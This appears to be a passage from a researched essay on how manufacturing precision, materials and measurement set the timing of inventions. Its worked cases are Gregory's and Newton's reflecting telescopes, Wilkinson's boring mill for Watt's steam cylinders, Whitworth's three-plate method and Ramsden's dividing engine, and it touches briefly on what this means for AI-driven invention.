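# How manufacturing precision, materials and instruments have set the timing of inventions

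## What it means for an invention to wait on tools or materials

Many inventions existed as sound designs years or decades before anyone could build them. Often the obstacle was physical, such as the lack of a machine that could cut parts precisely enough or a metal that stayed strong when hot. It is debatable whether a cleverer designer could have worked around these limits or whether somebody had to make the missing tools first, one after another. This matters to the current debate over how fast very capable AI could invent physical technology, because better design is what such AI could supply soonest.

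The reflecting telescope is a clear example. In 1663 the Scottish mathematician James Gregory published a design that gathered light with a curved mirror instead of a lens. A large concave mirror with a hole in its centre would bring the light to a focus, and a small concave mirror beyond that point would send it back through the hole to an eyepiece. The large mirror had to be a paraboloid and the small one an ellipsoid. The theory was right, and the design allowed for a short tube and an upright image. But according to the Biographical Encyclopedia of Astronomers' entry *Gregory, James* (2007), London opticians tried several times to make one and failed, and Gregory gave up.

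### A shaft in a hole

Gregory's opticians could not work within the tolerance that the design demanded. A tolerance is the largest departure from the intended dimension at which a part still works, and it is easiest to see on a simpler object, a round shaft turning in a round hole. Nobody can cut either part to an exact size, and nobody needs to. Department of Standards Malaysia's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2011), a national printing of the international standard, works through a pair with a nominal size of 36 mm. The hole may measure anything from 36.000 to 36.039 mm and the shaft anything from 35.950 to 35.975 mm. The fattest permitted shaft in the narrowest permitted hole leaves a gap of 0.025 mm. The thinnest shaft in the widest hole leaves 0.089 mm, a little less than the thickness of a sheet of office paper. Any shaft within its limits will turn in any hole within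 its own. (Engineers quote the tolerance as the full width of the permitted band, so 0.039 mm for this hole.)

Accuracy is how close a part or a measurement comes to the true value. JCGM's *measurement accuracy*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, uses the word in the same sense. Repeatability is how closely parts made to the same pattern agree with one another. *Understanding and modeling errors in machines*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Slocum, 2000), compares accuracy to telling the truth and repeatability to telling the same story each time. A lathe that turns out shafts of 36.10 mm, every one within 0.002 mm of the next, has excellent repeatability, but none of its shafts will enter the hole. Another lathe's shafts average 35.96 mm but scatter by a tenth of a millimetre either way. A few of those fit, and a patient workman can pick them out or file down the ones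 that are too thick. A workshop building a single machine can manage with the second lathe, but a factory that wants any shaft to go into any hole can't use either.

The shaft also has prerequisites, meaning the tools, materials, components or knowledge needed to make it. It needs a steel that wears slowly, a lathe, and a gauge fine enough to distinguish 35.97 mm from 35.98 mm. If a workshop has the steel and the lathe but no such gauge, the gauge is the binding constraint, the missing prerequisite that holds the work back when the others are in place, and buying a better lathe would not help. Once somebody makes the gauge, another prerequisite may become the binding constraint.

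People on the spot can misjudge which constraint is holding an invention back. Robert Hooke, the Royal Society's leading experimenter, seems to have done so with James Gregory's telescope, worrying about the curve of its mirror when the trouble was the grinding and polishing. The usual account, which MacTutor's *James Gregory and the Gregorian Telescope* repeats, is that the optician Reive tried and failed to make a parabolic mirror. Isaac Newton's letters, transcribed by The Newton Project, contradict it. Newton wrote in April 1673 that the trial had used a spherical mirror, the easiest kind to grind, and that it "was made very rudely". Hooke had tested Reive's mirror in the mid-1660s and got no useful result. He also reasoned that a spherical mirror cannot bring light to a point, and he found parabolas very hard to make, so he dropped reflecting telescopes. He conceded that poor workmanship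 had caused the mirror to fail only in 1672, when the Society had Newton's working instrument in front of it.

### Four ways an idea can wait

The most familiar limit is that nobody can make the required shape. Cameron (2012), in *Perfecting 'A Sharper Image'*, a history of telescope-making, explains that opticians ground mirrors by rubbing two discs together with an abrasive, a motion that naturally produces a sphere. A telescope mirror should be a paraboloid, which is slightly deeper in the middle and takes special strokes to produce. At a distance h from the centre of a mirror whose radius of curvature is R, the two surfaces differ by about h⁴/8R³. For a mirror 97 mm across with a radius of 900 mm, a size that the London maker James Short sold in the mid-eighteenth century, the difference at the edge is just under a thousandth of a millimetre. James Watt faced the same difficulty, at a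 much coarser scale, in getting the iron cylinder of his steam engine bored.

Sometimes makers can produce the right shape, but the material fails in use. Early makers of reflecting telescopes cast their mirrors in speculum metal, an alloy of copper and tin. Discs warped or shattered. Finished mirrors tarnished in air, so makers generally supplied them in pairs, and the owner used one while an optician repolished the other. Newton estimated that the metal absorbed at least a third of the light at each reflection, so a telescope with two mirrors would pass on less than half of the light it collected. John Hadley, the English instrument-maker who built the first sizeable reflector in about 1720, tried 150 recipes for the metal with a colleague before settling on one.

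Making one good mirror is a different achievement from making a thousand alike. Short made 1,342 telescopes and had the best reputation in the trade. Cameron calculates the surface errors of sixteen of Short's mirrors from modern tests by Rolf Willach, and they range from 0.06 to 4.43 wavelengths of light. Only two meet the long-standing standard for a reasonably good mirror, a quarter of a wavelength. Later owners may have spoiled some by repolishing, though Willach thinks not. Cameron suspects that Short could see the faults and sold the instruments anyway, because perfecting each one took more time than a tradesman could spare. If so, the variation reflects the cost of labour as much as Short's skill. Telescopes can tolerate such variation because the maker adjusts each one by hand, but products that depend on interchangeability cannot, because any part of a given kind must fit any assembly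 without further fitting.

Measurement was another obstacle. No gauge of the period could detect an error of a few hundred nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), so a maker could not know whether the last hour's polishing had helped. Hadley found a way to see the error without a gauge. He put a candle behind a pinhole at the mirror's centre of curvature and looked at the reflected spot through a magnifying lens, just inside the focus and just outside it. A perfect sphere gives the same appearance on both sides, while a paraboloid gives a particular lopsidedness, which the maker had to learn to recognise. William Herschel, the musician turned astronomer who discovered Uranus, later seems to have used a real star in place of the pinhole. Starlight arrives in parallel rays, so a true paraboloid looks the same on both sides of the focus, and the maker no longer had to judge the lopsidedness.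 But every test required a clear night and remounting the mirror.

These limits ran into one another. Without a test, for instance, nobody could learn which strokes produced the right shape.

### Working examples and practical devices

The wait for a reflecting telescope after Gregory's book of 1663 was anywhere from five to about seventy years, depending on which telescope counts as the invention. Newton had one working in 1668, with an aperture of less than two inches. Hooke built one to Gregory's plan in 1674. Science Museum Group's *Hadley's Gregorian reflecting telescope, c.1740* says that Hadley succeeded where Gregory had failed, with a reflector of 1721 that the Royal Society found to compare well with the best telescopes then available. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Gregorian telescope* credits Short, whose career began in the 1730s, with perfecting the grinding.

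Newton's small telescope was a working example, a device that shows the principle whether or not it is useful. Short's telescopes were practical devices, good, durable and cheap enough for people to use, at least if they could afford the three guineas for his smallest model.

USPTO's *2138 Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)* (2024), part of the manual for patent examiners, explains the American rules that governed patent applications before March 2013. Making an invention took both a conception and a "reduction to practice", so every invention had two dates. The patent normally went to whoever built the invention first, but someone who had the idea first and built it later could win by having worked at it diligently. Under section 2138.05 of the manual, a device counted as built only if tests showed that it would work for its intended purpose, but it did not have to be fit to sell.

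Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, sets a much higher bar for what counts as an invention. In The Roots of Progress' essay *Epistemic standards*, he argues that an impractical invention is only a demonstration, and that "the first practical X" just means the first X. His best example is the aeolipile, a spinning steam toy from the first century. According to one analysis he cites, Watt's engine had a quarter of a million times more torque, which may explain why Rome never put the aeolipile to work. Computers crossed a similar threshold with ENIAC, the electronic machine of 1945, which multiplied over 2,000 times faster than the electromechanical Harvard Mark I.

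Crawford's usage is a bit harsh on Newton, but the choice of date strongly affects arguments about delay. If the delay is counted from the idea to a working example, tools look unimportant, since one gifted person can often make a single specimen work. They look decisive when the count runs to a practical device, although part of that longer gap is ordinary development, which would have taken time in any workshop.

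### Building the tool, going round it, or putting up with less

Hadley responded to the limit by developing the missing mirror test and trying out alloys. This work had little to do with telescope design, but other people could use the results. Robert Smith printed the methods in a textbook in 1738, and Herschel used that book when he started making mirrors.

Newton changed the design so that it no longer needed the missing tool or material. He replaced Gregory's small ellipsoidal mirror with a flat one set at 45 degrees and specified a spherical surface for the large one, so neither mirror needed a difficult curve. He wrote to John Collins in December 1672 that he "chose the most easy & practicable way" to make the first trials.

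The gap between a sphere and a paraboloid is inversely proportional to the cube of the mirror's radius of curvature, so a spherical mirror can work well in a long telescope. One of Herschel's seven-foot telescopes had a mirror 170 mm across with a radius of curvature of 4,267 mm. Left spherical, it would have been wrong by about 84 nanometres, or 0.15 of a wavelength, which Cameron notes is better than all but one of Short's sixteen. But the error also grows with the fourth power of the mirror's width, and astronomers needed wide mirrors to see faint nebulae. A mirror twice as wide in a telescope of the same length would be out by 1.3 thousandths of a millimetre, more than two wavelengths. Newton's design also left the problems of the metal and the polish unsolved. He told Collins that forming the large concave mirror remained the "greatest difficulty".

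Most astronomers accepted a worse device, the long refracting telescope. Until about 1750 its main lens was a single piece of ordinary glass, which blurred the image and fringed it with colour. Makers reduced these faults by using lenses a few inches wide with very long focal lengths, some over a hundred feet. Newton thought in 1669 that a six-foot reflector might eventually do as much as a refractor of 60 or 100 feet, according to a letter that C82's *Mathematical Instruments* reprints in part. The long refractors were clumsy, but Christiaan Huygens worked out the nature of Saturn's rings with telescopes of this kind. A tolerable substitute makes a missing tool matter less, and probably makes people slower to look for it.

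### No demand, no money, or no idea

An invention can also be late because nobody wanted it, nobody would fund the work, or nobody had thought of it. In The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Crawford sorts these explanations using two gates. The first is technical possibility, which covers the scientific foundations, components, materials and manufacturing techniques an invention needs. The second is the market, which depends on whether anyone can make the invention at a price somebody will pay. Crawford's example of an invention stuck at the market gate is Korean movable type, which came before Gutenberg's but had little success. Graphene additives for lubricants seem to be a current example. They work in the laboratory, but Physics World puts graphene at $50,000 to $200,000 a tonne, more than five times the price of the most expensive additives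 in use.

Crawford measures an invention's delay only from the time both gates are open, and even then he expects a wait, because somebody has to get the idea, get free of other work, find money and try things that fail. He regards a wait of many years as normal for a recent invention, several decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries for earlier ones. In this scheme, a shortage of research money mostly slows inventors after the gates have opened.

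"Nobody thought of it" is the hardest explanation to establish, because it requires ruling out every other explanation. Crawford was once surprised that navies didn't signal with flags until the late 1700s, since flags need no machinery. He was much less surprised after reading that a crew needs a telescope to make out the details of a distant flag. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) finds more generally that some ideas that look late needed a precursor, and that good ideas could only rarely have come much earlier. Crawford has found more compelling examples of late inventions, including the cotton gin and the flying shuttle, a device that sped up weaving.

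A reader fairly objected in a comment on Crawford's essay on the gates that a scheme with so many causes can explain any delay. His essay on epistemic standards offers a stricter test. To show that a technical gate really held an invention back, he wants to see a strong motive, several earlier attempts, a measurable shortfall in something that matters in practice, and a new technology that removed the shortfall.

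The reflecting telescope fits the first three criteria well. Astronomers were struggling with hundred-foot refractors, Reive and Hooke both tried and failed, and the errors are measurable in wavelengths. It fits the new technology criterion less well, because Hadley's test needed only a candle, a pinhole and a magnifying lens, all of which Gregory could have bought in 1663. The test came late largely because nobody had thought of it, and a better theorist might have brought it forward by half a century. But that theorist would still have had to cast and polish one alloy after another to find out which of them made a usable mirror.

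## Boring a true cylinder for Watt's steam engine

James Watt, a Glasgow instrument-maker, thought of the separate condenser, his great improvement to the steam engine, in the spring of 1765. His first large engines started work in 1776. The usual explanation for the eleven-year delay, which is mostly correct, is that nobody could bore a big iron cylinder accurately enough until John Wilkinson, an ironmaster who also made cannon, built a new kind of boring mill. But Watt was also short of money for much of that time, and his engine ran well on one occasion before it had a Wilkinson cylinder.

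### Why the piston had to fit

Watt was improving on Thomas Newcomen's engine, which had pumped water out of mines since 1712. Its cylinder stood upright and was open at the top. Steam filled the space under the piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the air above pushed the piston down into the vacuum. The piston did not need to fit closely, because a layer of water on top of it sealed the gap. A little water always leaked through, but this mattered little because the engine sprayed cold water into the cylinder on every stroke.

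The jet wasted a great deal of heat, since each stroke cooled the iron and the next charge of steam had to warm it again. Watt condensed the steam in a separate cold vessel and kept the cylinder hot. This ruled out the water seal, because water leaking into a hot cylinder would boil, cool the iron and spoil the vacuum. Watt also closed the top of the cylinder and used steam instead of air to push the piston down. Any leak past the piston now sent steam that burning coal had produced to the condenser without doing any work. So the piston had to be tight with only packing and grease around it.

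Watt's first cylinder was 6 inches across and 2 feet long. According to *English and American tool builders* (Roe, 1916), nobody around Watt could bore even that satisfactorily, and he settled for one that a workman had hammered into shape. Ironworks had been boring cylinders for decades, though not very well, so the Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles was wrong to claim that the equipment to bore a simple cylinder did not exist anywhere (reprinted in The New Zealand Railways Magazine's *A Splendid Record*, 1929).

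In November 1765, Watt sent drawings to the Carron ironworks in Scotland. The cylinder that came back was the best Carron could make, but Smiles, in *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, calls it "very ill-bored", and Watt never used it. A model with a cylinder of seven or eight inches ran well in 1768, after about a month of patching, and this success led Watt to take out a patent. He built the full-sized trial engine, with an 18-inch cylinder and a five-foot stroke, in an outhouse at Kinneil, near Carron, and finished it in September 1769. Air leaked in and steam leaked out, even after he wrapped the piston in cork, oiled rags, tow, old hat, paper and horse dung.

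Roe quotes Watt's complaint that one 18-inch cylinder was three-eighths of an inch wider one way than the other "at the worst place". A round piston that just cleared the narrower diameter would leave a crescent-shaped gap on each side, up to three-sixteenths of an inch wide. The two gaps would total about 5.3 square inches, or 2% of the piston's area. Packing can fill such a gap if it is the same all the way along the cylinder. But if the bore was worse in some places than in others, packing that filled the gap at one height would jam or come loose at another.

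### From following the hole to following the bar

Founders cast engine cylinders hollow and then ran a cutter through the hole to clean it up, though some finished the inside by hand instead. According to Grace's Guide's *Early Boring Mills*, the cutter probably mostly followed the hole as cast, so a crooked casting gave a crooked bore. The tools were also slender. After trouble with boring bars breaking, the Coalbrookdale ironworks in Shropshire ordered a wrought-iron spindle for its new mill in 1734 that was 12 feet long and only 3 inches thick.

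John Smeaton, one of the leading engineers of the day, designed a much more powerful mill for Carron in 1769. A water wheel 18 feet across turned a long bar with a cutting head on the end, and workmen used a windlass to haul the cylinder over the head on a trolley. According to Science Museum Group's *Working model of Smeaton's boring mill, 1770*, the bar had only one bearing, a loose one at the driving end, so the heavy head sank to the bottom of the cylinder and did most of its cutting there. The workmen therefore bored each cylinder four times, giving it a quarter turn between passes. Smeaton also tried to take the weight off the head with a counterbalanced carriage that ran along inside the cylinder, but the carriage rolled on the same uneven surface that the cutters were meant to correct. Royal Society's *Boring mill* reproduces his drawing of the carriage.

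Wilkinson's mill at Bersham, near Wrexham, dates from about 1775. Science Museum Group's *Model, scale 1:12 of Bersham boring mill 1775* describes a reconstruction based on a plan of the works. Chains held the cylinder still in a heavy timber cradle. A water wheel turned a thick iron bar that ran through the cylinder and was supported by a bearing at each end. The cutting head fitted closely round the bar and turned with it, but could also slide along it. The bar was hollow, and a rod inside it connected to the head through a long slot in the bar's side. A weighted lever, working through a pinion and a toothed rack, pushed the rod to feed the head slowly down the cylinder.

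With this arrangement, the shape of the casting hardly affected the bore. Each cutter stayed at a fixed distance from the line between the bearings, so it cut a circle, removing more iron where the casting bulged inwards. The remaining errors came mostly from the bar and the fit of the head on it. If the bar sagged, the bore was still round but its centre line dipped. A permanent bend in the bar would swing the cutters outwards, making the bore wider in the middle of the cylinder than at the ends.

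The second bearing did a lot to prevent sagging. A bar held firmly at one end, with a load on its free end, bends sixteen times as far as the same bar resting on a bearing at each end with the same load in the middle. Thickness did even more, because the stiffness of a solid bar rises with the fourth power of its diameter. The larger Bersham bar was about 12 inches thick, four times as thick as the Coalbrookdale spindle, which makes a 256-fold difference. (The real advantage was smaller, since the Bersham bar was hollow and cast iron is less stiff than wrought iron.)

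The mill came only partly from cannon-making, though many accounts trace it there. In 1715 Johan Maritz improved the boring of cannon from solid castings by turning the gun against the tool. According to History of Information, Wilkinson took out a patent in 1774 for casting and boring iron guns. The gun trade gave him experience of heavy boring and a reason to invest in it. But a boring bar can enter a gun barrel from only one end, because the breech is closed. The mill's second bearing required a workpiece open at both ends, as a steam cylinder is before its covers go on. The bar of the Bersham mill had to pass through a hole before it could cut anything, so Wilkinson can't have used the mill to bore steam cylinders out of solid iron, as he did his guns, although that is the popular version given in Kottke.org's *How Precision Engineering Made Modernity Possible*.

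### An old shilling and a thin sixpence

In 1776 Watt's partner, the Birmingham manufacturer Matthew Boulton, wrote that the 50-inch cylinder Wilkinson had bored for their Tipton engine, which was already at work, "does not err the thickness of an old shilling in any part". Later writers often attribute the words to Watt, but Roe, citing John Farey's 1827 history of the steam engine, attributes them to Boulton. Watt told Smeaton that he could promise a 72-inch cylinder that would be out by no more than the thickness of a thin sixpence in the worst part.

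Eighteenth-century shillings were less than a twentieth of an inch thick. Claremont Review of Books' *Onward and Upward* and the Kottke.org piece both give a tenth of an inch, which is more than double. The Royal Mint lists a 1750 shilling at 6.02 grams and 25 mm across. Sterling silver weighs about 10.4 grams per cubic centimetre, so a flat disc of that weight and width would be 1.18 mm thick, or 0.046 inch. A catalogue entry at CNumis gives 1.21 mm for the shilling of 1787.

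An old shilling was thinner still, because Britain minted very little silver in the eighteenth century and the coins wore smooth. *The recoinage and exchange of 1816-17* (Clancy, 1999) reports weighings in which shillings had lost 11% of their weight by 1762 and 21% by 1787. In 1776 the loss was probably about a sixth, which leaves a coin 0.04 inch, or one millimetre, thick. University of Notre Dame's *British Silver Coinage* lists a 1787 sixpence weighing 2.95 grams and measuring 20.8 mm across, from which its thickness when new can be calculated as 0.033 inch. Sixpences in circulation had lost 36% of their weight by then, so a thin one was about 0.02 inch, or half a millimetre, thick.

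These errors set a limit on the leak. A gap of width g all the way round a piston of diameter D has an area of πDg. For a 50-inch cylinder and a gap of 0.05 inch, this is 3.14 × 50 × 0.05, or about 7.9 square inches. The piston's area is πD²/4, about 1,963 square inches, so the gap is 0.4% of it. The same calculation for the other figures gives the following results, all for an unpacked piston.

| Cylinder | Error | Open area (sq in) | Share of piston area |
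|---|---|---|---|
| 18-inch, Watt's complaint | 3/8 inch out of round | 5.3 | 2.1% |
| 50-inch, worn shilling | 0.04 inch | 6.3 | 0.3% |
| 50-inch, "tenth of an inch" | 0.1 inch | 15.7 | 0.8% |
| 72-inch, thin sixpence | 0.02 inch | 4.5 | 0.1% |

The figures for the larger cylinders are upper limits, because Boulton and Watt were both describing the gap at its worst point, not all the way round.

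Without packing, even a gap of 0.4% of the piston's area would have leaked nearly as much steam as the engine used. In a 50-inch cylinder that gap is 7.9 square inches. Steam at atmospheric pressure rushes into a vacuum at about the speed of sound, so roughly 0.8 kg would escape each second, or 1.6 kg during a two-second downstroke. With an eight-foot stroke, the cylinder holds about 1.8 kg. Watt therefore still needed packing after Wilkinson, but the better bore allowed the packing to work. In a cylinder of constant shape the packing wore to fit and set hard, and when it loosened, an engineman could tighten the screws that squeezed it outwards. In the earlier cylinders the tallow that greased the piston soon disappeared. Watt had tried thickening it with powdered black lead, which wore away the cylinder. Wilkinson's boring made the black lead unnecessary.

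### Waiting for a partner

The Science Museum Group's entry for a surviving bar from Bersham, *Cast iron boring bar and boring head*, suggests that Boulton and Watt's engine might not have succeeded without the bar. Given the dates, that claim seems a bit too strong.

Watt worked on the engine mostly in his spare time. The engine earned nothing, so he gave up his shop and became a surveyor, laying out canals. By 1767 he had run up debts of £1,000. John Roebuck, the founder of the Carron works, took over the debts in return for two-thirds of the invention, hoping to use the engine to drain his flooded coal mines. In October 1768 Roebuck complained that Watt kept improving the design instead of building an engine of a proper size. The engine at Kinneil had a faulty cylinder, and Watt's new condenser also worked badly. By then Roebuck was sinking into debt himself. He could not pay for the patent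 as he had agreed, so Watt had to borrow the money from the chemist Joseph Black.

Boulton was a better partner for Watt than Roebuck, and he was available the whole time. In February 1769 he wrote to Watt that the engine would need "money, very accurate workmanship, and extensive correspondence". He wanted to build a factory for it, with better tools than anyone would buy to make a single engine, and he thought he could make engines 20% cheaper that way. But Roebuck had offered him the rights for only three counties, and Boulton declined because he wanted "to make engines for all the world". The engine made almost no progress for the next five years, until Roebuck's finances collapsed and Boulton took over his share.

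Boulton had the Kinneil engine shipped to his works at Soho, near Birmingham, where better workmen put it together. In November 1774 Watt told his father that it "answers much better than any other that has yet been made". According to Smiles, the engine still had the tin cylinder that came with it from Scotland. Boulton replaced this with an 18-inch iron cylinder from Wilkinson in 1775. He held back from spending heavily on a factory until Parliament extended the patent that year.

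Watt had a working engine before he had a true cylinder. From about 1770 to 1774 the main obstacles seem to have been money and the terms of the partnership, since nobody was paying for a serious attempt at anything better. Boring seems to have mattered more once the partners wanted to sell large engines. One small engine with a tin cylinder, watched over by its inventor, was little evidence that a 50-inch engine could run day and night at a mine. Smeaton saw the engine at Soho and admired it, but predicted that it would fail because workmen could not make anything so complicated on a large scale. There was no lack of customers. Boulton's friend William Small had told Watt that four or five Cornish copper mines were about to close because coal for their Newcomen engines cost too much.

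The boring mill itself may not have had to wait until 1775. Wilkinson made it from an iron bar, a water wheel, a rack, timber and chains, all of which had long been available. Coalbrookdale had asked for its spindle of 1734 to be "as true as may be", and Grace's Guide takes this as a hint that the cutting head travelled along it. If so, part of Wilkinson's idea was already forty years old. Smeaton was a very good designer working on this exact problem, but Roe says that neither he nor Watt thought of carrying a heavier bar right through the cylinder to a second support. As with Hadley's test for telescope mirrors, a better idea could probably have come years earlier, provided that somebody could make a long bar straight enough.

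Watt had no way to avoid the need for a true cylinder, but he later found a way to do without planing machines. The end of an engine's beam swings in an arc, while the piston rod has to move in a straight line. The obvious way to keep the rod straight was to run it between flat metal guides, but the planing machines needed to make them did not appear for another thirty years. In 1785, by Roe's date, Watt joined the rod to the beam through pivoted links that kept its motion very nearly straight without guides.

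### Boulton and Watt's own mill

For about twenty years Boulton and Watt relied on Wilkinson for their cylinders. Customers could buy several other parts of an engine wherever they liked, but the partners insisted that the cylinder come from Wilkinson. In 1795–96 they built the Soho Foundry and set out to bore their own.

When Watt's firm built its own boring mill, other makers had already copied Wilkinson's principle, and a plan of his Bersham mill survives among the firm's papers. The firm's engineer, Peter Ewart, proposed boring the cylinder upright, because a cylinder chained on its side can change shape when workmen release it and stand it up. A horizontal boring bar also sags under its own weight, and metal shavings collect at the bottom of the bore. Watt rejected the proposal and had Ewart build a horizontal mill.

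Ewart first tried the large mill on 1 December 1796, and it vibrated. Replacing a pair of gears with a worm drive, in which a screw turns a toothed wheel, helped a little, and replacing other gears with belts helped more. William Murdoch, another of the firm's engineers, modified the mill again at the end of 1798. The firm also ordered a larger boring bar from the Low Moor ironworks, which arrived in mid-1799. The mill went into service that October, nearly three years after the first trial, with its own three-horsepower engine. It took 27.5 days to bore its first cylinder, a 64-inch one. At that rate it could have bored about thirteen such cylinders a year. In June 1801 the firm increased the engine's power to four horsepower.

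## How a more accurate tool is made from a less accurate one

Machine tools pass on their errors to the parts they make. A planing machine cuts a flat surface by sliding a piece of metal past a cutter, so a bend in its slides puts a bend in the work. If that work becomes a slide for another planing machine, the second machine will cut bent surfaces too. Joseph Whitworth, who became the best-known toolmaker in Victorian Britain, complained in 1840 that lathes and planing machines were "continually reproducing surfaces similar to their own", in a paper that Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth* quotes. If toolmakers could only copy existing surfaces, each generation of tools would be less accurate than the last.

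Tools became more accurate because engineers found procedures that expose, cancel or average out errors without a better tool for comparison. *Self-Calibration*, by Evans, Hocken and Estler, surveys many of these procedures. The most famous makes three flat surfaces out of three rough ones.

### Three plates

Whitworth began trying to make flatter metal plates in the 1820s, while working in London for Henry Maudslay, the leading machine-builder of the time. The best flat surfaces then were made by planing two plates and grinding them together, but Whitworth thought they were never truly flat. He put a thin layer of colouring on one plate and rubbed another over it. The colour came off in patches on the high spots, so he scraped those down and repeated the test until the colour spread evenly. But two plates can match perfectly when one is domed and the other hollow, so he added a third plate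 and made it match both.

Let a, b and c be the heights of the surfaces of plates A, B and C above a perfect plane at a given point, positive for a bump and negative for a hollow. Plates A and B touch everywhere if each bump meets an equal hollow, so a + b = 0. A 0.1 mm dome against a 0.1 mm hollow satisfies this, so two matching plates need not be flat. Matching C to both plates adds b + c = 0 and a + c = 0. The first two equations make a and c equal, and the third makes them sum to zero, so all three heights must be zero. If A is domed, B and C must both be hollow to fit it, and two hollow plates cannot fit each other.

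A workman does not know these heights, so he has to flatten the plates in stages. Holtzapffel, in *Turning And Mechanical Manipulation*, a manual of the 1840s, tells him to choose two plates that seem to be wrong in the same way, take equal amounts off both until they fit, and then try the third against them as the "arbiter". Suppose B and C are both hollow by 0.1 mm. Placed together, they touch only at the rim, with a 0.2 mm gap in the middle. If the workman takes exactly 0.1 mm off each rim, both become flat. If he takes 0.11 mm off B and 0.09 mm off C, they still fit, but B is now domed by 0.01 mm and C is hollow by the same amount. The error has shrunk tenfold in one round. He then fits A to one of them, finds the new mismatch and starts again. The method doesn't need an accurate tool, but he can't correct errors too small for the colour to show.

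The equations don't account for the workman having to turn one plate over to put it face to face with another. Like closing a book, this brings the left side of one against the right side of the other. The reversal makes no difference to a dome or a bowl, but it lets a twist go undetected. Ash, in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, gives the example of three identical square plates, each with two diagonally opposite corners high and the other two low. When any two are put face to face, every high corner meets a low one, so all three pairs match even though none of the plates is flat.

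The height of such a plate at a distance x across and y up from its centre is kxy, where k measures the twist. Turning the plate over changes x to −x, so the two heights are kxy and −kxy, which cancel. Sliding one plate over the other doesn't expose the twist, because a shift of s changes kxy to kxy − ksy, and the extra term is only a tilt, which the loose plate takes up by rocking slightly. Giving one plate a quarter turn does expose it, because high corners then meet high corners.

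In theory, plates with a more complicated saddle shape can still match after a quarter turn, though Ash could not find such a shape. It has four high and four low sectors round the centre, so a quarter turn brings each high sector to where the next one was. But the plates stop matching as soon as they slide sideways, so a workman who both slides and turns them will find the error. The same symmetries matter in testing optical flats with interferometers, which compare surfaces using light waves. Griesmann (2006), in *Three-Flat Test Solutions based on Simple Mirror Symmetry*, splits each surface into a part that is the same on both sides of a vertical line and a part that reverses across it.

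### Scraping, grinding and an old dodge

Grinding two plates together wears both wherever they touch, so it mixes their errors. If one plate is flat and the other hollow, grinding makes the hollow one less hollow and the flat one slightly domed, according to Wonders of World Engineering. With scraping, the workman finds the error first and then removes metal from one spot on one plate, so he can share a correction equally between them. Grinding can still produce flat plates if he works through three of them in rotation, because using a third plate removes the curve that two can share. *The Whitworth Three Plates Method* (Weinhoffer, 2017) sets out a six-step sequence that does this with abrasive alone. Scraping gives better control over the errors that remain.

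Whitworth may not have been the first to make flat plates in threes or to finish them by scraping. James Nasmyth, Maudslay's assistant, recalled in his autobiography (reprinted by Bibliomania) that Maudslay's men made plates three at a time, rubbed them together and finished them with scrapers. He believed the method was "a very old mechanical 'dodge'". Cantrell and Cookson (2002), in the collection of biographies *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age*, treat his account with some caution because Nasmyth and Whitworth may have disliked each other. They conclude that Maudslay understood the importance of flat surfaces but that his own were imperfect. According to Linda Hall Library's *Joseph Whitworth* (2020), Maudslay's plates were flat to within a thousandth of an inch and Whitworth's were a hundred times flatter, though that ratio seems rounded.

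The method could have come much earlier. It needs only three metal plates, a file, a hard scraper and some coloured grease, all of which a workshop of 1700 could have had. Whitworth said that mechanics underrated both the value of a true surface and how easy it was to make one. Demand was also weak, because nearly all machinery in the late eighteenth century was wooden with metal fittings, and a wooden frame moves too much to benefit from a surface true to a thousandth of an inch. According to Cantrell and Cookson, an all-metal lathe would have made other machine tools fairly cheap to build, but the first one would have taken a huge amount of chipping and filing by hand, and nobody could be sure of customers. In terms of Jason Crawford's two gates, the method seems to have been technically possible long before there was a market for it.

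### Dividing a circle

A flat surface can be made without a flat reference because a plane is the only shape that passes every test. Angles can also be calibrated without an outside standard, because the angles round a point always add up to 360 degrees. Estler (1998), in *Uncertainty Analysis for Angle Calibrations Using Circle Closure*, shows how. Suppose a circle is divided into n parts that are meant to be equal but have unknown errors a₁ to aₙ. An observer compares each part with a fixed angle, such as the angle between two mirrors, whose error x is also unknown. Each comparison gives a difference m = a − x. The errors of the parts sum to zero, so the average difference is −x, and adding x to each difference gives the error of that part. If a circle in three parts gives differences of 4, 1 and −2 seconds of arc (a second is 1/3,600 of a degree), the average is 1, x is −1, and the parts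 are out by 3, 0 and −3 seconds.

In the 1770s, the London instrument-maker Jesse Ramsden built a machine that used the closed circle in a more practical way. Navigators needed sextants with accurate scales, and the Commissioners of Longitude paid him £615 for the machine and its secrets. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Ramsden's Machine* (1797 edition) reprints his description. A screw turned a bell-metal wheel 45 inches across with 2,160 teeth on its rim. Six turns of the screw moved the wheel, and the sextant on top of it, through one degree. The screw's head had 60 divisions, each equal to 10 seconds of arc, or about 0.0011 inch at the wheel's rim.

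The hard part was spacing the teeth. Ramsden marked the rim into 240 parts with compasses, dividing it by five, then by three, then in half four times. He worried about the divisions by five and three, so he drew another circle, divided it by repeated halving alone, and found no noticeable difference where the marks could be compared. He then notched a steel screw so that it cut like a saw, pressed it against the rim at one mark and turned it nine times to cut nine teeth. He lifted it off, reset it at the next mark and cut nine more. Resetting the screw kept errors from accumulating. Even if the rim had been a whole tooth too long for the screw, each group of nine teeth would have been out by only 1/240 of a tooth, or 2.5 seconds of arc.

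Finally, Ramsden ran the cutter continuously round the wheel about 300 times. The cutter gripped several teeth at once, and the group changed as the wheel turned, so it gradually evened out the differences between neighbouring teeth. This made the wheel more regular than the marks he had started from, though no machine can have the "perfect equality" he claimed for it.

Ramsden also used an inaccurate screw to make the more accurate one. Grace's Guide's *Jesse Ramsden* describes his lathe, in which a master screw pulled the cutting tool along the work. The master's pitch, the distance the tool advanced with each turn, was wrong by 1%, and Ramsden cancelled the error with gears of 198 and 200 teeth. This works only when the error is the same along the whole screw. For a later machine that divided straight scales, he pulled the tool with a steel band wrapped round a hub, and trimmed the hub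 until exactly 600 turns of the driving shaft moved the tool five inches.

Ramsden was doing this in the same decade that John Wilkinson bored a 50-inch cylinder to within the thickness of an old shilling. The two workpieces were similar in size, but the smallest step on Ramsden's wheel was nearly forty times finer than Wilkinson's error. That level of precision existed in 1775, but in a trade that made small, lightly loaded and expensive things.

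### Screws without a master screw

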